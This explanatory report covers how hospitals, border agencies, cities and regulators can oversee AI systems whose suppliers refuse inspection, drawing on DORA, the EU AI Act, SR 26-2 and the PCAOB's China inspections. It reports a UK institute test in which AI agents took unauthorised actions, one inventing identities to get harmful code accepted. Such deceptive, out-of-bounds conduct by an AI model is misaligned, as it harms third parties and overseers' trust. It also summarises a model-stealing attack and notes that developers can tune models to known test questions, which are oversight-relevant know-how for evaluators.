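# AI systems that cannot be audited: what overseers can do when a supplier refuses inspection

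## What does it mean to depend on an AI system that cannot be inspected?

An audit of an AI system examines the system, its records or its maker against a standard set beforehand. Many organisations that depend on AI cannot carry one out. They rent a model from a company that keeps its workings secret, receive results from another government's software, or reach the public through a platform whose terms they did not help write. They are still accountable for the results. If a discharge letter leaves out a drug allergy, the patient complains to the hospital, whether a doctor or a rented model wrote the letter.

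The *supplier* is the company, state or platform that owns or runs the AI system and decides who may inspect it. The *dependent organisation* uses the system and is accountable for the consequences. The *overseer* is the person or body that must judge whether the use is safe, such as a regulator, a board, an internal risk team or a procurement authority. An *inspection right* is a contractual or legal right to examine the system, its records or its maker, directly or through an agent.

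The supplier is often a chain of companies. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tool that drafts part of the discharge letter at the university hospital in Groningen. Epic Systems, which makes the hospital's records software, chose and maintained the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o running on Microsoft's cloud. The hospital's researchers could not adjust or replace the model, and Epic kept the prompt confidential. A right to inspect Epic would not by itself have included a right to inspect OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an audit of a company building on someone else's advanced model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

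### What an audit adds to a test

The Groningen study covered one week in April 2025, when the hospital discharged 1,065 patients. Physicians had finished letters for 300 of them, and the researchers paired 292 of those letters with a summary from the model. Two clinicians read each pair without knowing which version was the model's. The clinicians found the model's summaries about as correct as the physicians' letters and more concise, but less complete. In 95.5% of cases, both clinicians said they would trust the physician's version in routine care, compared with 85.3% for the model's.

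A hospital would first need a standard to turn such a test into an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing as systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. Mehri and colleagues compared the model with physicians, which helps a hospital choose between the two but does not show whether either is good enough.

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Cen and Alur describe three kinds of auditor. Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, external auditors are hired by it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, are not hired by it. The Groningen study does well on independence because Epic had no part in the design, the choice of cases or the analysis.

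An audit also needs evidence that the supplier did not select, and the study met this requirement only in part. The researchers chose the patients, but Epic had refined the prompt through internal evaluations whose results are not among the study's evidence. An auditor with a full inspection right could demand those results and much more. Brundage and colleagues list system logs, incident reports, approval emails, board minutes and staff interviews among the things a company might open up. They want auditors both to measure how a system performs and to verify particular claims by its maker.

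### Three kinds of access

How much an auditor can learn depends on what access the supplier gives. The usual terms for kinds of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which borrows two from software testing and adds a third. One of the paper's examples, a chatbot that panders to its users' political views, shows how these kinds of access differ.

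An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs. The auditor might ask the same question twice, once as a self-described conservative and once as a self-described liberal. If the answers differ, that is solid proof of a fault. If they match, the auditor has learned only about the questions asked, because no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

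*White-box access* lets an auditor examine the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its behaviour, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. The auditor can then check whether a simple classifier can predict the user's politics from the activations. If it cannot, the model probably does not encode the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of matching answers to users with different politics.

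*Outside-the-box access* gives an auditor information about how people built, tested and deployed the system. An auditor might discover from the training records that the developer took its data from an unrepresentative group of people, which would be hard to tell from the system's answers or weights. The auditor would then know which biases to look for.

Many levels of access fall between black-box and white-box. For example, a supplier might show the probability the model gave to each word as well as its output. Cen and Alur think better of black-box access than Casper and colleagues do. They call it the minimum any auditor should have, because its findings are certain to be about the system being audited and because the same test works on any design. They also concede that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

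Evaluators also need enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to work as separate quantities, and outside evaluators are often short of all three. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for such models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A paying customer has only shallow access, but keeps it for as long as the subscription lasts.

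### A hospital, a border agency and a city

The first of three invented organisations is a hospital group that uses a closed model to draft discharge summaries and to order tests and medicines. It produces 200,000 summaries a year, about as many as four hospitals as busy as Groningen's. Its board, the overseer in this example, will tolerate one harmful omission in 10,000 summaries, or 20 a year.

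The board worries about omissions because they appear to be the most common fault. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries of patient records. The physicians flagged 46 omissions and five fabrications. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a reader can check each statement in a summary against the record but has no list of what the summary should include. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built software to find omissions and had two clinicians review its suggestions for 25 AI-written summaries. The software found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary that at least one of the clinicians confirmed.

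That figure is far above the board's tolerance of one in 10,000, but the tolerance covers only *harmful* omissions, those that injure a patient, and most omissions do not. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had each written their own notes on the same six cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft, which suggests that it seldom mattered much. So the hospital has to measure harmful omissions, which are far rarer than omissions in general and harder to recognise.

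The supplier lets the hospital submit any patient record and read the resulting draft. It refuses to let the hospital inspect the weights, the standing instructions sent with every request, the training data or the supplier's own test results, and it will not let the hospital question its engineers.

The border agency receives a risk score for each arriving traveller from an AI system that another state runs. Its officers decide whom to question partly on that score. The foreign state does not disclose the model, the data behind the scores or what any particular score means. It also refuses to score made-up travellers, so the agency lacks full black-box access because it can read the outputs but cannot choose the inputs. Sharing of this kind can be more open. *Automated Targeting System Global* describes traveller-screening software that U.S. Customs and Border Protection offers to partner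 governments under a free licence. Those governments write their own rules and keep control of their own data.

The city sends flood warnings and evacuation notices through a dominant social media platform, where a ranking system determines which residents see them and how soon. The platform gives the city a view count for each post but will not disclose how the ranking works or which neighbourhoods a warning missed. Real emergency services also depend on social media platforms. *Engage and Mobilize!* (Purohit, Buntain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 150 emergency professionals in the United States and Europe, and those in local agencies rated social media very highly as a way to reach the public.

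### Closed to this customer, or closed to everyone

All three suppliers refuse to let their customers inspect their systems, mostly citing trade secrets or security, but others may still be able to. If the city is in the European Union, its platform may well have an auditor already. The Digital Services Act (2022) requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Under the EU regulation on how these audits are conducted, the platform itself hires the auditor. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its obligations under the Act, not whether a flood warning reached a particular district.

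Outside evaluators may likewise have had a few days to test the hospital's model before release, though probably none of them studies discharge letters. The border agency is in a worse position. The foreign state may have its own inspectors, but they do not work for the agency or report to it, so in practice no outsider can inspect the system.

Sometimes the supplier cannot explain the system either. For *Computer says no fly*, Lighthouse Reports interviewed the makers of software that rates the risk posed by airline passengers. The chief data scientist of one, the Swiss start-up Travizory, called its algorithms "black boxes" and said that how the software reaches a decision is "kind of a mystery". A right to inspect that company would give an auditor access but not an explanation of the software's decisions. Audits of the most advanced models face a more general limit. Brundage and colleagues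 describe four levels of audit, the highest of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible for anyone.

If someone else can audit the system, the overseer needs that auditor's findings and a reason to believe them. If nobody can, a certificate can't be based on an audit, no matter who signs it.

### Four questions for any evidence

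A *safety guarantee* is a claim about harm, with its limits and the evidence for it. It is seldom a certainty. Suppliers, evaluators and certifiers all offer such guarantees, and four questions help an overseer judge them.

In the Groningen study, clinicians read 292 Dutch summaries from a single week and rated the model's work about as highly overall as the physicians'. This provides little evidence about whether harmful omissions are as rare as one in 10,000 summaries. At that rate, 292 summaries would contain an average of 0.03 harmful omissions, so finding none would be no surprise. A model ten times worse would also produce 292 summaries without a harmful omission about three times in four. The clinicians also judged unedited drafts, whereas physicians at Groningen must review and edit each draft in daily use, so a claim about finished letters would need separate evidence.

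A supplier can shape the evidence about its system without lying. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who grant private access can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The city should ask whether the platform could have shaped the view counts, since the platform does the counting.

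A claim about an AI system may stop being true after an update. Suppliers change models, prompts and surrounding software, often without the customer's involvement, so the hospital could run an excellent test in April and be using a different model in June. Brundage and colleagues say an audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

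An assurance should count for less if the supplier loses nothing when it turns out to be false. Platforms that break the Digital Services Act risk fines of up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover, though a fine doesn't help a resident who never received the warning. The hospital might write a penalty or a right to suspend the service into its contract. The border agency can complain to the foreign state or stop using the scores.

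### The options

An organisation that depends on an AI system it has no right to inspect has five options, most of which it can combine. It can refuse to use the system, either entirely or for the tasks where an error would do most harm. It can test the system from outside, by running its own inputs or by comparing outputs with what later happened. It can add *compensating controls*, which are safeguards that stand in for the missing inspection, such as having a pharmacist check every order the model places. It can accept *structured access*, in which the supplier lets chosen outsiders examine part of the system on terms that protect its secrets. Or it can rely on another party's audit, certificate or official review in place of its own, which is called *assurance reliance*.

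## Why do suppliers refuse inspection, and what can the law do about it?

Before settling for any of these options, an organisation should find out whether the supplier's refusal is final. Suppliers have given way in the past, mostly when a regulator backed the customer. They also have some good reasons to refuse.

### The case for refusing

An AI company's most valuable property is easy to copy. A model's weights are a computer file, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. A competitor could read a prompt once and reuse it. Companies protect both mainly as trade secrets, and EU and US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A supplier that opened its files to every customer could lose both the secret and its legal protection. A confidentiality agreement helps, but an auditor who has seen how one company trains its models will still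 have that knowledge if a competitor hires them next.

Inspection also creates more ways to steal a model. Hackers might steal the password of any outsider who has access to the weights, and a foreign intelligence service might bribe that person. Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without the weights through *distillation*, in which they collect the model's answers and train their own model to imitate them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic built filters into its Claude Fable 5 model to block attempts to extract or replicate its capabilities. An auditor who sends a hundred thousand test questions and saves the answers looks much like someone distilling the model.

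Even slightly deeper access can leak part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using information about word probabilities that the ordinary paid service provided. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. Those probabilities would be useful to an auditor too, because they reveal more about the model than its text does.

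A supplier must also protect its other customers. Many organisations share the same hosted model. The logs that would show how it handled one hospital's requests may also contain another hospital's patient records, and the supplier has promised both hospitals confidentiality.

Suppliers may also refuse because hosting every customer's auditors would be a heavy burden. Suppose a supplier has 5,000 institutional customers and each sends auditors for three days a year. Over 250 working days, the supplier would host an average of 60 audit teams a day, most of them asking the same questions.

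States have further reasons to refuse inspection. If the border agency learned that a certain pattern of ticket purchases raises a traveller's score, and the information leaked, smugglers would buy their tickets differently. Some of the data behind the scores may also come from a third country that shared it on condition that the foreign state not pass it on, so showing it to the agency would break a promise to an ally.

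Suppliers usually withhold more than these arguments justify. The risk of theft is a reason to keep the weights on the supplier's own machines, but not to hide how often the model left out a medicine in internal tests. Other customers' privacy is a reason to filter the logs before an auditor reads them. The cost of 5,000 audits is a reason to do one audit that all the customers can use. Suppliers also fear, but seldom say, that an inspection might find a serious fault and give the customer grounds to sue. A customer can test for this motive by offering terms that meet the stated objection. For example, the hospital might offer to read the internal test results at the supplier's office and take no copies. If the supplier still refuses, theft was probably not its main concern.

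### Bargaining power

A supplier can keep refusing inspection for a weak reason if it can afford to lose the customer. If the hospital pays ten cents per summary, its 200,000 summaries bring the supplier $20,000 a year, less than a serious audit would cost. The hospital has connected the tool to its records and trained its doctors to use it, so leaving would be expensive. The hospital would do better to negotiate alongside other hospitals, or through a national health service that buys for all of them.

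A government can sometimes trade for access. The United States wanted records of airline passengers flying from Europe, which the EU could withhold. Their agreement on these records, in place since 2012, provides for regular joint reviews, for which the US Department of Homeland Security must give the European team appropriate access to documents, systems and staff. The border agency may likewise have data that the foreign state wants.

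The city has little leverage over the platform because it pays nothing to post its warnings there, and its residents would stay even if the city closed its account.

### The model that Britain could not test

Even a government with expert testers can lose its access. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models before release, but developers take part voluntarily (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic once gave it broad access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, configurations closed to the public and internal security information, and that it had used their findings to improve its safeguards.

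On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life-science work, without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) describes fears in Britain that Washington alone would review the most advanced models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that similar American bodies did get access.

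Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Semafor reported that on 9 September Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. The British government said that its institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

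None of this explains why the company treated Mythos 5.1 differently from its predecessor. As Ticong points out, the earlier Mythos 5 was also limited to selected US organisations, yet the institute tested it. In 10 of 122 runs in those tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by agents running on Mythos 5. One of these agents invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations. There is no public evidence that this episode led to the refusal in September.

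Anthropic may have made this decision because the US government wanted it to. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", and that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. However, Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out, so either the policy had exceptions or it does not fully explain Anthropic's decision. By the time of the Politico report, the two companies had launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

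The United States had already blocked foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Two weeks after blocking Mythos, it let Anthropic supply the model to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) was describing a shift of power from the AI companies to the government. Washington might therefore stop an American developer from honouring an inspection right that a customer has negotiated.

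On 12 October the British government announced that its institute would again test models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Britain had a close alliance and skilled testers to bargain with, yet its access was in doubt for about six weeks. It regained access through diplomacy, which is easier to reverse than a law.

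### How banks gained the right to inspect cloud providers

Banks faced a similar refusal about fifteen years ago, when they began to rent computing from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Bank supervisors expected to be able to inspect any firm that did important work for a bank, but the cloud providers offered standard contracts without audit clauses. The providers argued that inspectors' visits would endanger other customers' security, and that a certificate from an independent auditor should be enough.

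The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, had authority over Dutch banks, though not directly over the American cloud companies they used. Dutch law barred banks from outsourcing work in a way that obstructed supervision, so a provider that refused inspection risked losing every bank in the Netherlands as a customer. In the early 2010s the central bank reached agreements with several providers, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, that gave it the right to examine the services they ran for Dutch financial firms.

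Customers then began pooling audits to reduce the cost. In 2017 the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, in which European banks and insurers agree on the questions, send one team to audit a cloud provider and share the findings. The European Banking Authority accepted pooled audits in its cloud recommendations that year. In its 2019 outsourcing guidelines, it also let banks use certificates and a provider's own audit reports, but told them not to rely on these alone over time for critical work.

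The banks' pooled audits are an encouraging precedent, but AI is harder to audit this way. A data centre's locks, backups and staff permissions matter to all its customers, so one team can check them for everyone. A pooled audit of an AI supplier could likewise establish how it tests updates and who can read customers' data, but not how often the model makes a dangerous omission in a discharge summary, because that depends on the hospital's records and on how its doctors use the drafts. Banks also had a supervisor who could bar them from signing an inadequate contract, which most hospitals and cities lack.

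### What financial regulators expect of the customer

The EU has since written the banks' gains into law through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital services that these firms buy from outside suppliers, which will usually include a hosted AI model.

Article 28 makes the financial firm fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations, even when it outsources work. The firm must decide in advance, based on risk, how often it will audit a supplier and what it will examine. If the service is technically complex, the firm must check that its auditors have the necessary skills. Its contracts must allow it to leave if, among other things, the arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the firm effectively. The firm also needs an exit plan for services that support critical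 or important functions.

Under Article 29, a firm must consider before signing whether it could replace the supplier, and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor. A bank that bought a tool built like Groningen's would have to consider the model's developer and the cloud provider as well as the software company. Supplementary rules from 2025 require the bank to check that subcontractors supporting a critical function grant it the same inspection rights as the main supplier does.

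Under Article 30, if a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm, anyone it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The supplier must cooperate fully. The same article lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. For example, a bank might accept a pooled audit or an independent auditor's report instead of searching logs that contain other banks' data.

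That exception exists to protect other clients, so a supplier cannot invoke it to protect trade secrets or avoid costs. The supplier also needs the bank's consent to use the alternative. But a bank with little bargaining power may agree too readily and never use the inspection right in its contract.

DORA has two further limits as a tool for inspecting AI. First, it requires an audit clause only for critical or important functions, so a bank can use a closed model for minor work without one. This gives the bank a reason to describe the work as minor. Second, DORA is mainly about whether digital services are secure and keep running. An inspector relying on it could ask how the supplier protects its servers and recovers from a failure. It is much less clear whether the clause would oblige a supplier to open its weights or training data, and a supplier would contest that reading.

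US regulators rely more on the bank's own judgement. On 17 April 2026 three agencies issued new guidance, known as SR 26-2, on the mathematical models that banks use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers models from vendors. The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but they still expect someone, inside or outside the bank, to validate the model. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and comparing its outputs with what later happens. If the comparison shows a persistent error, the bank can adjust the outputs.

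The guidance gives a bank little leverage over a vendor that refuses to share this information. The 2011 version it replaced advised banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had developed a product. The new text recommends that banks understand the product, but no longer advises them to require that evidence. The guidance is also unenforceable. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

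A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Banks are to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. The guidance therefore covers the conventional statistical models that bank examiners have known for decades, but not the closed language models that are hardest to validate. If it applied outside banking, it might well cover the border agency's risk score but not the hospital's discharge summaries.

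The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a consultation report on 10 June and released the final version, with 12 voluntary practices, on 15 October. Under Practice 12, as summarised in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), financial institutions should manage their dependence on outside AI providers with attention to performance, transparency, data quality, concentration in the supply chain and business continuity. Practice 8, which is also relevant to closed systems, recommends explainable models where appropriate and additional controls where transparency is limited. An institution that cannot see inside a model may therefore still use it if it adds such controls.

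After the consultation, the board added material on third-party risks, transparency, documentation and AI agents, but the practices remained voluntary. GFMA (2026), a trade association for the financial markets, had asked in its response that neither the practices nor their case studies become prescriptive rules. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the board did not design the June draft for the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help with them. *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, predicts that the practices will still influence supervisors, and advises institutions to strengthen their management of third-party risk.

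Of these three sets of rules, only DORA gives a customer much leverage in a negotiation, because a European bank can tell a supplier that the law forbids the bank to sign without an audit clause. An American bank can say only that its regulators favor understanding vendor models, and it cannot cite SR 26-2 for this if the model is generative.

### What authorities can demand of suppliers

Some authorities have direct powers over suppliers. Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector, and one of the three leads oversight of each company. The lead overseer can demand documents, open investigations and inspect premises. A company that does not cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer's security recommendations are not binding, but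 if the company ignores them, national supervisors can order banks to stop using its service.

The first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Oversight thus reached the companies that host many AI models before it reached some of the leading developers. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the company consents and the country's authorities do not object. After the events of September 2026, the United States might not agree to an inspection of a frontier developer.

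The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates them, and the financial regulators can then demand information, commission expert reviews, give directions and restrict a company's services to financial firms. The regulators' rules came into force in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks as though the banks performed them themselves.

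These powers all exist to protect the financial system. The EU's AI Act applies to *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks, whoever their customers are. Article 53 requires a developer to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The developer must also give a shorter set of information to companies that build products on the model, including the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the type and origin of its training data. The developer may protect its trade secrets when sharing this information with those companies. For the most capable models, the documentation for the AI Office must also describe the developer's evaluations and their results, but the information for customers need not include them.

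Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects that one of the most capable models poses a serious risk at EU level, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

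The duties in Article 53 have applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers are closer to a full right to inspect frontier models than anything a customer is likely to negotiate, but only the Commission can use them. It must keep what it learns confidential, so even if it examined the hospital's model thoroughly, the hospital might never see the results.

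Two of the Act's exclusions also matter at borders. The first covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. It does not cover a system that is also used for ordinary policing. The second covers foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, if those authorities offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

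### Whom each supplier can still refuse

The hospital's supplier can still refuse inspection by the hospital and its board. EU law gives hospitals no counterpart to the audit clause in DORA. If the hospital is in the EU and builds its own tool on the closed model, it is entitled to the customer documentation under Article 53. This would give it some information about the training data but need not include any test of discharge summaries. The supplier cannot lawfully refuse the Commission, but the Commission is more likely to look for large-scale dangers than for missing drug allergies. Software that orders medicines may also count as a medical device. If it does, its maker must open its records to an approved inspection body, which may also visit important suppliers. The hospital should ask which company counts as the maker, because it may be the maker itself if it assembles the tool.

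The foreign state can refuse inspection by anyone on the border agency's side. The agency has no contract that a court could readily enforce against another government, and its own regulator cannot send inspectors abroad. Even if neither exclusion in the AI Act applied, the Commission would have no practical means of searching a foreign ministry. The agency's best chance is a clause in the agreement between the two states, modelled on the joint reviews of passenger data. It has to ask for that clause before it starts to depend on the scores, while it can still turn down the agreement or withhold something the other state wants. Its own government also needs nobody's permission to limit how officers use the scores.

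The platform can refuse the city, which is only one of its millions of users. In the EU, however, the Digital Services Act lets the Commission require the platform to explain how its ranking system works, hand over data and admit inspectors. The platform must also admit the auditor it hires each year and give approved researchers data for studying certain risks to society. The city can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, or persuade a university to apply for data on how emergency warnings spread, but either could take months, too long to help during a flood. A city in the United States has no comparable federal law to invoke, and the platform can refuse it without giving a reason.

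## When does refusing to use the system work?

A customer that cannot inspect a system can refuse to use it, either to protect its own patients or residents from the system's faults or to press the supplier to allow an inspection. A hospital can protect its patients this way even if the supplier never notices. Pressure works only if the supplier would rather allow an inspection than lose the business.

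### Removing the risk

If the hospital never switches the model on, the model cannot leave an allergy out of a discharge letter. No test could give the board a stronger guarantee about the model's safety, but physicians would still have to write the 200,000 letters. Suppose model-drafted letters would contain 40 harmful omissions a year, and letters physicians write unaided contain 30. Refusing the model would then prevent 10 of these omissions a year but leave the hospital above its board's limit of 20. The hospital should therefore measure its physicians' letters as strictly as the model's before it decides.

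Refusal can also be partial. The hospital could let the model draft letters, which physicians read and edit, but not place orders. The border agency could stop using the foreign scores, though its officers would then need another basis for choosing whom to question, and their hunches might be worse than the scores. The city cannot keep its residents off the platform, so it can only make sure that warnings also reach them another way, such as by text message.

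### When a supplier gives in

A supplier that thinks only about money should open up when

p × V > C

Here p is the supplier's estimate of the chance that the customer will carry out its threat to leave. V is the value of the business the supplier would then lose, and C is what disclosure would cost the supplier.

If the supplier expects the hospital to keep paying its $20,000 a year for another five years, V is $100,000, ignoring running costs. Suppose an inspection would cost the supplier $250,000 in staff time and legal work, and the supplier sees a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it $75 million. The risk of a leak adds an expected $750,000, so C is $1 million. Even if the supplier is certain the hospital will leave, disclosing costs it ten times as much as refusing.

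Suppose 100 hospital groups of the same size buy together. V rises to $10 million, while C hardly changes if one inspection serves them all. The supplier should yield if it thinks the chance of a joint walkout is above 10%. If it thinks the chance is 30%, a bloc of 34 groups would be enough.

But each group in the bloc would prefer to keep the tool while the others give it up. If the supplier expects only a quarter of the 100 groups to stop using it, the threat is worth 0.3 × $2.5 million, or $750,000, and refusing inspection is again cheaper for the supplier.

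Customers can also reduce C by asking for less. Letting the hospital read internal test results at the supplier's office might cost the supplier $20,000. If the hospital has a 30% chance of leaving, the supplier's expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × $100,000, or $30,000. A single hospital could then persuade the supplier to agree, unless the supplier fears that thousands of other customers will ask for the same thing.

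C also includes the damage from any fault the inspectors would find. If a credible threat clearly outweighs the ordinary costs of inspection and the supplier still refuses, the overseer should become more suspicious of the product.

### How US inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

The best test of this condition comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read an audit firm's working papers and judge whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but they do not repeat the audit. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and gave it authority over foreign auditors as well. China kept the board's inspectors out on national security grounds through more than a decade of negotiation.

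In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect, if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was obstructing its inspections. The PCAOB (2021) made its first such finding in December 2021, against mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 firms there had signed audit reports for 191 companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion.

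The sum at stake was much smaller than $1.9 trillion, because a company that loses its New York listing keeps its business and can list elsewhere. Orrick's *Capital Markets Alert* (2022) notes that the ride-hailing company DiDi had already announced a move from New York to Hong Kong. If a trading ban would have cost the companies 5% of their value, the loss would have been about $95 billion, and American shareholders would have borne some of it. The Act mainly increased p, because a fixed procedure would now lead to a ban.

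On 12 August 2022, five Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life Insurance, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A Hong Kong lawyer said that Beijing had worried most about access to the accounts of state-owned companies, and that their departure would let it compromise on the rest (Murdoch, Wu and Xie, 2022, *Chinese NYSE delistings could pave way for audit deal with U.S.*). Two weeks later, China and the United States signed an audit agreement. An AI supplier under similar pressure might withdraw its most sensitive product and open the others to inspection, so an overseer should check which products have been withdrawn before counting such an agreement as a success.

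The PCAOB (2022) had set three conditions for complete access. It alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, its staff would see full working papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone involved in the audits. More than 30 of its staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement. They examined eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and deliberately included state-owned companies and other types of case that China had previously withheld. The Chinese authorities handed over every document without redactions. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, so the SEC never had to impose a trading ban.

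The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In each of the seven, they believed the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. The PCAOB reported that such results are common when it inspects firms in a country for the first time. Inspectors choose audits partly for their risk, so these results don't estimate how often Chinese audits fail. They do show that Beijing's refusal to allow inspections had kept the regulator from seeing serious faults.

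Congress kept up the pressure by shortening the three-year period to two. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, over its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025). In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a September 2025 speech, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, reported critical findings at every firm the board had inspected in China and Hong Kong. He also said that about 70 companies based in mainland China had gone public in the United States so far that year, most of them with auditors from outside China, and promised to scrutinize those audits closely.

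American politicians disagree about how complete the access is. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025), Scott and Representative John Moolenaar complained that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. The PCAOB's 2022 account contradicts the claim about withholding, at least for the first inspections, but it also shows that Chinese officials arranged the witnesses' appearances and transferred the documents. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether access was "robust". *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement.

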